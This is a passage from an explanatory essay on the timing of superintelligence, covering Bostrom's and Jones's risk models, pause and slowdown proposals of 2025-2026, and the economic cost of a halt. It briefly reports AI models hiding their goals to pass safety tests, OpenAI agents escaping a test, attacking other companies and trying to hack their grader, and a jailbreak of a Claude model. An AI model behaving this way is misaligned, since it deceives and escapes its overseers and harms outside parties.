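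Bostrom acknowledges that the best launch date also varies from person to person. By this formula, an 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying each year would accept an AI risk of up to 66 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, so waiting another year barely shortens their expected lifespan. People who are poor or in pain have more to gain from an early launch, provided they share in the benefits. Bostrom therefore argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should build sooner.

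### A short pause near the end

Bostrom does not oppose every pause. He thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length, because he expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent and before they release it or scale it up. Researchers can then examine the actual system, run it under tight restrictions and use its abilities to help with the research, whereas before they could only study weaker systems and guess which methods would carry over.

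He expects this burst of progress to fade. In his model, researchers make very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and moderate progress for several more years. Once they have solved the easier problems, waiting longer brings little benefit. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of his scenarios, it is also worth speeding up earlier development so that the late pause can begin sooner.

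Bostrom then adds safety tests to the model. Developers begin without knowing whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five levels in between. They run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30 percent of the time, so one result is weak evidence, but a series of results can separate very dangerous systems from fairly safe ones. The best launch date therefore depends on the results. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

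The tests work in the model because a dangerous system cannot recognise them. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, doubts that this would hold. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its goals and abilities, and he points to growing evidence that existing systems are starting to show this kind of awareness. He was answering a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that people would know if such a system existed. His argument also counts against Bostrom's tests, because a long run of passes is no reason to launch if dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones.

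Competition is another obstacle, because a late pause requires developers to stop just when their system has become most valuable. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, partly because such a pause would end on its own when another company caught up. But he estimates that the current lead is a few months, which is about as long as the first burst of safety research and shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his model. Longer pauses would need an agreement among the leading developers or their governments.

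### How much risk is a richer world worth?

Bostrom counts years of life, while the usual economic case for AI is about income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer.

In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Society can switch it off at any time. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent, which is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. Americans currently value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, a ratio of roughly six. Society should therefore keep using AI until people are rich enough for the ratio to reach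 ten.

That level of wealth depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, however rich they already are. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten. That takes 40 years, during which society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. When gamma is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as income grows. The ratio reaches ten after only 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer, and the total risk of extinction is 4 percent.

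If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, society should not use the AI at all, whichever value of gamma is right. The benefit is then only five times the risk, which is too little when a year of life is already worth six years of consumption. Jones says he made up the 1 and 2 percent figures, but they show how much the decision depends on the size of the risk.

His second model treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they first use AI. It also allows for two larger benefits. One is a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite, and the other is medical progress that halves the death rate and so raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

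| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable have little left to gain from money. Jones prefers these values and finds the near-total recklessness implied by a gamma of 1 unappealing. Extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way, and they directly offset the years that extinction would take. The economic case for accepting a high AI risk therefore depends mostly on medical advances, as it does for Bostrom. Someone who expects AI to bring faster growth but no great medical advances has little reason to accept even a 5 percent risk.

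Jones's first model leaves out the growth that would occur without AI. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, Houlden (2024) adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. In one case this shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15, because people who switch AI off still get richer. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if extra income keeps much of its value as people get richer, and if either the pause achieves the larger reduction or people care a great deal about the future. The gain reaches 3.27 percent of the value of the future in the best case, and the losses in the cases where the pause is not worthwhile are around 0.4 percent.

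### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's main calculation and Jones's both treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the risk they should accept. Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars explains why, since humanity would still have a future after losing a tenth of its people.

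In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of people whom superintelligence kills. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where Bostrom also posted his paper, pointed out that the paper's 97 percent threshold would then justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for slightly more than 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept that trade, even if it raised average life expectancy. Bostrom could reply that the certain killing is unfair in a way that an equal risk for everyone is not, but his formula has no term for fairness.

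Two people who agree on every fact about AI can reach different conclusions about when to build it only because they disagree about whether future generations' interests count. With a starting AI risk of 20 percent, safety progress of 5 percent a year and the lower background risk of 0.069 percent, someone concerned only with humanity's survival should wait 54 years. Someone using Bostrom's formula and death rate should build immediately.

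At today's death rate, more than 3 billion people would die during a 54-year wait, mostly from ageing and illness, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. But building it immediately would carry a one-in-five chance of killing more than 8 billion people and preventing all later generations from being born. People who favour waiting tend to overlook the deaths that would occur in the meantime, and Bostrom's paper is valuable because it makes them hard to ignore.

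Häggström objects that Bostrom chose to publish the half of the analysis that favours speed. Bostrom's best-known earlier work was about the vast number of people who might live in the future, and in 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström dreads the paper reaching policymakers and worries that it will encourage Amodei to press ahead. He also thinks that limiting the analysis to people now alive lets Bostrom deny having recommended anything and say he only calculated what the person-affecting view implies.

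Readers on LessWrong made similar complaints, and Bostrom answered several. He said that the person-affecting view is not his complete moral position, but that it may be one part of a reasonable position and is worth examining separately. He also argued that governments act more in line with this view than with one that counts all possible future people equally. They spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations, and they often leave those generations with large debts.

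Budgets do give little weight to future people, but people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any. Many who would not pay higher taxes to benefit people in the year 3000 would still be appalled if humanity ended in 2100. Even a modest concern for the future can change Bostrom's results considerably. Another commenter altered his model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and 5 percent safety progress, they would accept a delay of about seven and a half years, even at Bostrom's high death rate, and the delay would reduce the risk of extinction to less than 14 percent.

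Jones shows that concern for later generations can also justify taking more risk with AI. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give later generations more weight, but if it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. This is because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population permanently larger, and his measure of welfare adds up everyone's wellbeing. In his simpler example, doubling lifespans doubles the population, which would justify a risk of up to 50 percent. People can reject this result if they think a larger population is not better in itself, or if they expect later generations to find the same medical advances more safely.

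### Preferences and consent

Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, but they may want other things too. Several LessWrong readers pointed out that parents want their children to outlive them, and that many people would hate to see the world end even if they were about to die. Bostrom argues that concern for family members roughly cancels out, since people who love their grandchildren may want a later launch while people who love their grandparents may want an earlier one. Häggström notes that this answer covers only relatives who are alive now.

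Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's thresholds. He suspects most would find the question absurd if they were offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030. He may be right about their first reaction, but people often change their answers to strange questions when they have time to think. Elderly patients also value staying alive more than their relatives expect. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in return for excellent health.

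Other readers questioned the outcomes that Bostrom compares. He considers extinction and long, healthy lives for everyone, but superintelligence could also give a few people complete power over the rest, and some of those rulers might be cruel. A life of inescapable servitude could be worse than death, and curing ageing would prolong it. Bostrom's average also doesn't show who receives the treatments. If only a tenth of people received them, the average remaining lifespan would still rise to 176 years, and a 77 percent risk of extinction would be acceptable under his formula, even though the other nine-tenths would face that risk and gain nothing.

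DaystarEld, another LessWrong commenter, objects that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will greatly extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would make a much longer delay worthwhile.

In his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström argues that nobody should impose a risk of this kind without informed consent. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far, so he suggests requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper never mentions informed consent.

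In Bostrom's medical comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation. A company that launches superintelligence would be operating on 8 billion patients at once, including those who had refused. People generally need permission to put someone else's life at risk, but they do not need it to decline to build something that might save a life. This difference weakens the reply from defenders of speed that nobody asked the sick and the elderly to agree to a delay either. A majority vote would not fully solve the problem, because the minority would face the same danger and future people could not vote at all, like the passengers in the Routleys' story, who had no say in whether the parcel travelled on their bus.

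### Nuclear caution and betting everything

The history of nuclear power gives people another reason to distrust arguments for waiting. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world. He argued that they made nuclear power slow and expensive to build, which forced countries to burn more fossil fuel and helped cause today's climate crisis. He worried that people who wanted to stop AI might be making a similar mistake, although he allowed that the verdict on the anti-nuclear movement could still change.

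Denmark's use of coal supports Aaronson's view that caution can kill people. But he goes too far in saying that anti-nuclear activists were destroying humanity's future. The cost of reactors and lower demand for energy also held nuclear power back, and climate change is unlikely to cause extinction.

Alexander replied that he agreed about nuclear power and thought excessive caution had also done great harm in housing and medical research. But he argued that AI was different, because a faulty reactor fails in a limited way, while a faulty superintelligence might pretend to work well until it was too late to stop it. He used an idea from gambling to explain why a technology with good odds could still be a bad bet.

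A gambler with $1,000 can guess coin tosses correctly three times out of four. Each correct guess doubles the stake, and each wrong guess loses it. If the gambler stakes everything on each of five tosses, the average result is about $7,600, but there is a 76 percent chance of ending with nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler would stake half the money each time, which lets it grow quickly without ever risking all of it. Alexander concluded that society should take many chances on technologies such as nuclear power, because it can recover from the ones that go badly. But if it took ten gambles on technologies that each had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, its chance of surviving them all would be 1 in 1,024.

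The comparison explains why a good record with earlier technologies is weak evidence about one that could cause human extinction, but it helps less in deciding how much risk to accept. The Kelly criterion treats losing everything as infinitely bad, so it would rule out any risk of extinction, however small. Alexander did not want to go that far. He noted that even the first vaccination carried a tiny chance of disaster, and he agreed with Aaronson that it would be depressing if the world never tried to build AI and died of something else a century or two later.

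When gamma is 1, Jones's first model uses the same assumption as the Kelly criterion about how extra money loses its value, yet a one-in-three chance of extinction can be acceptable in it. This is because Jones gives extinction a value of zero and today's life a limited positive value, so enough wealth can make up for the risk. The LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* describes the risk Jones calculates as Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the risk of catastrophe a person would accept in return for some great benefit.

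One of Alexander's readers objected that refusing to build a technology is also a bet with everything at stake. This is partly true if there is a background risk, because that risk accumulates and disaster becomes almost certain after a long enough wait. But at 0.069 percent a year, the cumulative risk would take more than three centuries to reach 20 percent, and people could use some of that time to reduce the risk of building the technology.

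In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson says that he might accept up to a 2 percent chance of existential catastrophe, his "Faust parameter", to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Separately, he estimates a chance of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, and he thinks it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He thinks catastrophe from other causes this century is much more likely, and he favours continuing AI research with "extreme caution".

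His comparison has the same weakness as Alexander's, because he describes survivors of the other catastrophes arguing around a fire about what went wrong. But his conclusion is quite robust because his estimate of AI risk is low. With a starting risk of 2 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, the timing model gives no reason to wait at the higher background risk. At the lower background risk, the best wait is about eight years, which raises humanity's chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points. With Alexander's starting risk of 20 percent and the same low background risk, waiting raises that chance by 15 percentage points.

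## What a halt to AI would take away today

In the timing models, humanity either builds superintelligence or waits. The proposals from 2025 and 2026 are more varied. Some would stop developers from training stronger models, one would stop data centre construction, and others would only slow development or prepare for a later slowdown. None would switch off all the AI that people now use.

### What each proposal would remove

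Yudkowsky and Soares want the strictest limits. Their book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit developers to 10^24 arithmetic operations when training a model. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 20 times as many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Better algorithms and chips would gradually let developers do more within the limit, so MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement also proposes restricting research in some areas.

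Under the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, people could keep today's AI applications if they were safe. That exception may have seemed easy to apply at the time, but it is harder now that models can find serious security flaws in widely used software. A government that judged these models unsafe would take them away from the companies that use them to find and fix flaws.

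In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The British peer and former minister Lord Hunt backed the prohibition in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), adding that governments could let beneficial uses of AI flourish. But the statement sets no threshold for the ban. Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so a cautious government might set its limit far below that point and adopt something like MIRI's treaty.

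Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in March 2026 that would stop the construction of new AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Companies could keep running their models and training stronger ones on the chips they already had. A company short of chips might even divert some from serving customers to training. The bill could therefore make AI services scarcer and more expensive without preventing superintelligence.

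Other proposals would change little at first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company expects it would slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It adds that a credible pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

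In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including several chief scientists, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown rather than begin one. It quotes a count by the AI researcher Andrew Trask that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. Soares thought the wording far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, and that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed like that about its safety.

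Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for developers to slow down, though not to stop training models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that those countries then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. In a sequel in late November, he proposed laws including a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI.

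A slowdown can also be small. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei's proposed legal minimum is 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic has offered to slow to 85.

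Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Over six generations, the 14-day wait in Anthropic's voluntary promise would add up to 12 weeks, and the 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and only the law comes close to that. Even the law might gain less time than its waits add up to, because researchers could keep working with older models during each one.

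| Proposal | Models in use | Training stronger models | New computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Kept if safe | Banned above a low limit | Tracked |
| October 2025 statement | Kept | Banned at an undefined point | Not mentioned |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Kept, perhaps at a higher price | Allowed on existing chips | New data centres stopped |
| Anthropic's June call | Kept | Slowed or paused if rivals verifiably do the same | Not mentioned |
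| "Pacing the Frontier" petition | Kept | No change yet | No change yet |
| Amodei's plan | Kept | Allowed, but slower | Allowed |

All six proposals would mainly prevent new AI from being developed. Only MIRI's treaty and the data-centre bill might also take away some of what is already in use, and neither would take away nearly as much as Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban did.

### Living with today's models

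The world would still change a great deal if AI stopped at today's models. Anthropic considers this possibility in *When AI builds itself*, although it thinks progress is unlikely to stall. It expects that companies of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000 as businesses learn to use existing models. It also reports that Mythos Preview, a model it had given to selected organisations, found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks. People were finding flaws faster than they could fix them, so they needed faster repairs more than a better model.

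A ban on training stronger models might even make existing services cheaper for a while, because companies would have many spare chips and might cut prices to keep them in use. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went on running models for users. That share has probably grown since then, so the effect on prices would be smaller now.

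However, the models' information would become increasingly out of date unless developers could update them, and criminals would have years to study the models' weaknesses. A workable treaty would need to allow maintenance without letting developers use it to hide work on more capable models. Users would also lose the improvements they had been expecting. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people whom better models might have saved would die during a long halt, but hospitals would still have everything they use today.

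### If AI investment went into reverse

A halt could harm the economy even if every existing model kept running, because investors have spent so much on the next ones. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made this argument in November 2025. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth, and wrote that "we can't afford to go backwards" because a reversal would risk a recession.

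Earlier that month Sacks had ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies, saying that if one failed, others would take its place. The two remarks are consistent because a halt would affect every developer at once, though he was warning of a recession rather than a collapse.

The share of growth that comes from AI can be misread, because AI investment adds to growth only when it rises. If it rises from 1 percent of the economy to 2 percent in one year, it adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. If it stays at 2 percent the next year, it adds nothing, and if it falls back to 1 percent, it subtracts about a point. A slowdown that kept investment level would weaken growth, but the recession Sacks describes would require investment to fall.

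Estimates of AI's contribution in 2025 differ enormously:

- Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year.
- Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about 39 percent of growth in the first three quarters to investment related to AI.
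- Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution for the whole year at "basically zero".

Imports explain much of the disagreement. When an American company buys a $100,000 server made in Taiwan, investment rises by $100,000, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate output. The purchase adds nothing to American output until the server is put to use. Furman's figure does not subtract imports, and it includes software that has nothing to do with AI. He also pointed out that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries grow.

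If much of the equipment is imported, a halt would damage American output less than one would expect from the headline figures, and would do more damage to Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips. American construction workers would still lose jobs. Relatively few of the job losses would be at the leading developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had about 26,000 employees in July, according to the LinkedIn figures that Trask used for his count of signatures.

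Some totals also count the same money twice. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to invest in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Anyone who adds up the company announcements counts Nvidia's money once as an investment and again as a sale. Official output figures avoid this by counting only final products.

### Shares, savings and contracts

Far more money is at stake in the stock market. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in the same shares. The second figure probably covers shares of every kind. If AI shares alone made up a third of wealth and 40 percent of the market, all shares together would make up more than 80 percent of wealth, leaving very little for houses, savings accounts and everything else. If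 the third does cover all shares, AI shares would account for about 13 percent of wealth, and Americans would lose between 6 and 7 percent of what they own if the prices of those shares halved.

That would be painful, and other shares would probably fall too. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash as severe as the one that followed the dot-com boom would cost American households more than $20 trillion. They would spend less, which would lower economic growth by about two percentage points before counting any fall in investment.

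The dot-com crash is a useful comparison. The Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. The United States had an eight-month recession, and unemployment rose from about 4 percent to more than 6 percent. Many investors lost their savings, but people kept using the internet, and later companies used the cables that bankrupt ones had laid. A halt to AI might be harder to recover from, because the government would forbid the improvements that might otherwise bring investors back.

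A crash does more damage when companies have borrowed heavily or promised to spend money they do not yet have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its sales were running at about $20 billion a year. The commitments included a reported $300 billion contract with Oracle, which was borrowing to build the data centres. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that some of the $1.4 trillion was a plan that OpenAI could change.

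Contracts like these make a halt more expensive every year, even if nobody comes to rely on AI itself. A bank that has lent money for a half-built data centre would lose money in a halt whether or not anyone needed the building. If enough lenders failed together, they could cause a financial crisis, and in rich countries such crises have tended to strengthen the far right. A government that decided on a halt could reduce this danger by supporting lenders with taxpayers' money, and it would have to spend less if it acted before companies signed the next round of contracts.

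In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei describes a political trap in which AI is worth so much money that people find it very hard to impose any restraint on it. This explains well why a halt is unlikely, but the same financial interests give investors a reason to exaggerate how much a halt would hurt everyone else.

### Three partial tests in 2026

Several events in 2026 showed on a small scale what a halt might bring. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the White House imposed export controls that shut down that model and the related Claude Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which amounted to asking it to fix insecure code. The restriction was still in force about a week later.

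This was a real withdrawal, and it caused a good deal of disruption. But customers had been using Fable for only three days, and they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were less capable but still very good. Like Germany and Japan when they closed reactors, they had something else to switch to. The episode suggests that people can quickly adjust to losing the newest model. It doesn't show what would happen if a government withdrew every model after hospitals and companies had relied on them for years.

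According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause applied to models in development, not to the products people were using. It showed that a leading developer could stop for 11 days without waiting for its rivals. But a company can make up 11 days quite easily, so the pause is weak evidence of how investors or researchers would respond to a halt that lasted for years.

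The fall in AI shares came closest to the recession that Sacks feared. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent on November 5, and on December 4 it was still about an eighth below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. If that last worry contributed to the fall, the prospect of restrictions had already helped lower share prices, which supports part of Sacks's argument.

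Yet AI services kept running while investors lost money. A fall of this size is common in stock markets, and it is too early to know whether a recession will follow. A ban on training stronger models would probably cause a much larger fall, since many share prices depend on the profits investors expect from models that do not exist yet.

A slower pace would not necessarily have the same effect. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on November 30, after Amodei announced the waiting period and the delay in training. Investors evidently did not see a delay of several weeks as a disaster for the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, and they may have been pleased that he asked for so little.

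A loss of share value, a loss of service and a collapse are therefore separate. Fable's users lost a service without a crash, and shareholders' losses did not take away any services. Either loss would become a collapse only if it disrupted food, power or government, and none of these events did.

### How Amodei changed his mind

Amodei's position changed a lot in 2026, though less than the title of his September essay might suggest. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same systems almost as quickly, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought democratic countries could moderate the pace only slightly, by denying China advanced chips and using part of their lead to work more carefully.

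By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compared frontier models to aircraft. He proposed compulsory testing by independent experts and a government power to block unsafe releases. He thought more aggressive measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not yet want them.

Amodei gave two reasons for going further in September. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because developers were using it to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could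 take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He had also come to think that extra time would be more useful. When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought researchers could have done little with one, because models were too weak to show the dangers that mattered. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn much more from them. In the terms of the timing model, he now believed that the risk was greater and that a year of research would reduce it by more.

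In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. None of these is that society would collapse without AI. Although he expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade, he now thinks a delay of a year or two would be worthwhile. Someone who expects less benefit from AI has even less reason to consider a short delay unbearable.

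Critics can fairly point out that Anthropic earns money from the technology and has an interest in rules it can accept. Amodei's proposals would also restrain its competitors. But Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman, one of those competitors, agreed with him and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Musk, another competitor, wrote "Dario is right" seven months after predicting that the United States would fail as a country without AI and robots.

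### Rivals who might prefer to slow down

Even if the heads of the leading companies all want to slow down, they need help from others to do it. Axios describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would be safer if all of them slowed down but would lose by slowing down alone.

Some of their statements suggest a slightly different problem that would be easier to solve. Suppose a company values everyone slowing down at 3 points, everyone racing at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing while others slow down is worth more than 3 points, say 4. The company then does better by racing whatever its rivals do, so it will slow down only if somebody can punish it for cheating.

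But racing alone might be worth only 2 points, since there is little benefit in being first to build a system that nobody can control. In this situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, the company would prefer to slow down if it thought its rivals were more than 50 percent likely to do the same. It would need good evidence of what they were doing, but not the threat of a penalty.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports both descriptions. The company expects it would slow down if others verifiably did so, as in an assurance game. It also warns that developers would have an enormous incentive to cheat in secret, because whoever carried on could inherit the lead. It adds that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier systems for verifying arms treaties took decades to build.

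American companies also face a legal obstacle. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and an agreement to delay better products could look like a cartel. The Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to consider waivers. The government should be able to fix this fairly easily if it wants to.

China is a harder case. Its best models are some months behind the American ones, so American companies could slow down for about that long before they lost the lead. Amodei wants to extend the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, 2026), while also seeking an agreement with Beijing. The restrictions might make Chinese leaders less confident of winning a race and so more willing to negotiate. But they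 might equally convince those leaders that the United States wants a slowdown only to stay ahead. MIRI's treaty would avoid that suspicion by making the two countries equal partners from the start, but it would need more cooperation than either government has shown.

Some people doubt that anyone can control the pace of AI development. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, who thinks people who believe they can are "deluding themselves". Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, thinks China might go ahead if the United States stopped. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a developer can slow down on its own for a few weeks, but a delay of a year or two would be a much greater test.

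Rivalry also changes who a slowdown would hurt. A company that stopped alone could lose its customers and investors to competitors, even though the public would hardly notice. If every developer slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, but everyone would wait longer for better medicines and software. Companies therefore have good reason to fear stopping alone, but that fear is very weak evidence of how well the rest of society would cope if they all stopped.

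## Is frontier AI the only remedy?

In October 2026, Elon Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that only AI and robots could solve the US national debt. A month earlier, he had backed Amodei's call to slow AI development. The two positions are compatible if solving the debt can wait a year or two. His claim that nothing else would work is the No substitute premise, and economists published several studies in 2026 that help to test it.

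### Debt, interest and growth

Musk expects AI to raise output so quickly that prices fall and the government's debt becomes easier to carry, according to IBTimes UK's *'1,000% Going Bankrupt'*. In February he predicted that output would be growing faster than inflation within three years. Faster growth would help, but falling prices would add to the burden, because the government owes a fixed number of dollars and each one becomes harder to raise in taxes when prices fall.

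Economists measure debt as a share of the country's yearly output. If that share is *d*, it changes each year by roughly:

*b* + (*r* − *g*) × *d*

Here *b* is the primary deficit, the gap between government spending, excluding interest, and revenue. The average interest rate on the debt is *r* and the economy's growth rate is *g*, both including inflation.

*An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026) applies official projections to this problem. The government owes outside lenders about 99 percent of a year's output. The $40 trillion total also includes money it owes its own trust funds. The primary deficit stays at around 2 percent of output, and from 2031 the interest rate is higher than the growth rate. Under current law, debt reaches 175 percent of output by 2056, and by the formula it would still be rising by more than three percentage points a year.

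The economy would have to grow two points faster than the interest rate to hold debt at 100 percent of output with a primary deficit of 2 percent. That is difficult because faster growth usually raises interest rates too. But no particular level of debt bankrupts a country, and Japan's debt has been much larger relative to output for over a decade.

### How far AI could improve the budget

In a Brookings Institution working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) modelled four kinds of AI boom. One raises productivity throughout the economy, one disrupts the job market, one mainly improves health, and the last combines all three. In the first, which they describe as a once-in-a-generation boom, the yearly deficit falls to about 2 percent of output by 2036. That is almost five percentage points, or about $2.2 trillion, lower than it would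 otherwise be.

An AI boom would also have side effects that cost the government money. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives the paper's estimates:

- Better medicine could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, all drawing pensions and health benefits.
- About 6 million fewer people might be working, so they would pay less tax and claim more support.
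- More income would come from profits and investments, which the government taxes more lightly than wages.
- Higher interest rates could add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt by 2036.
- An arms race in AI could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over ten years.

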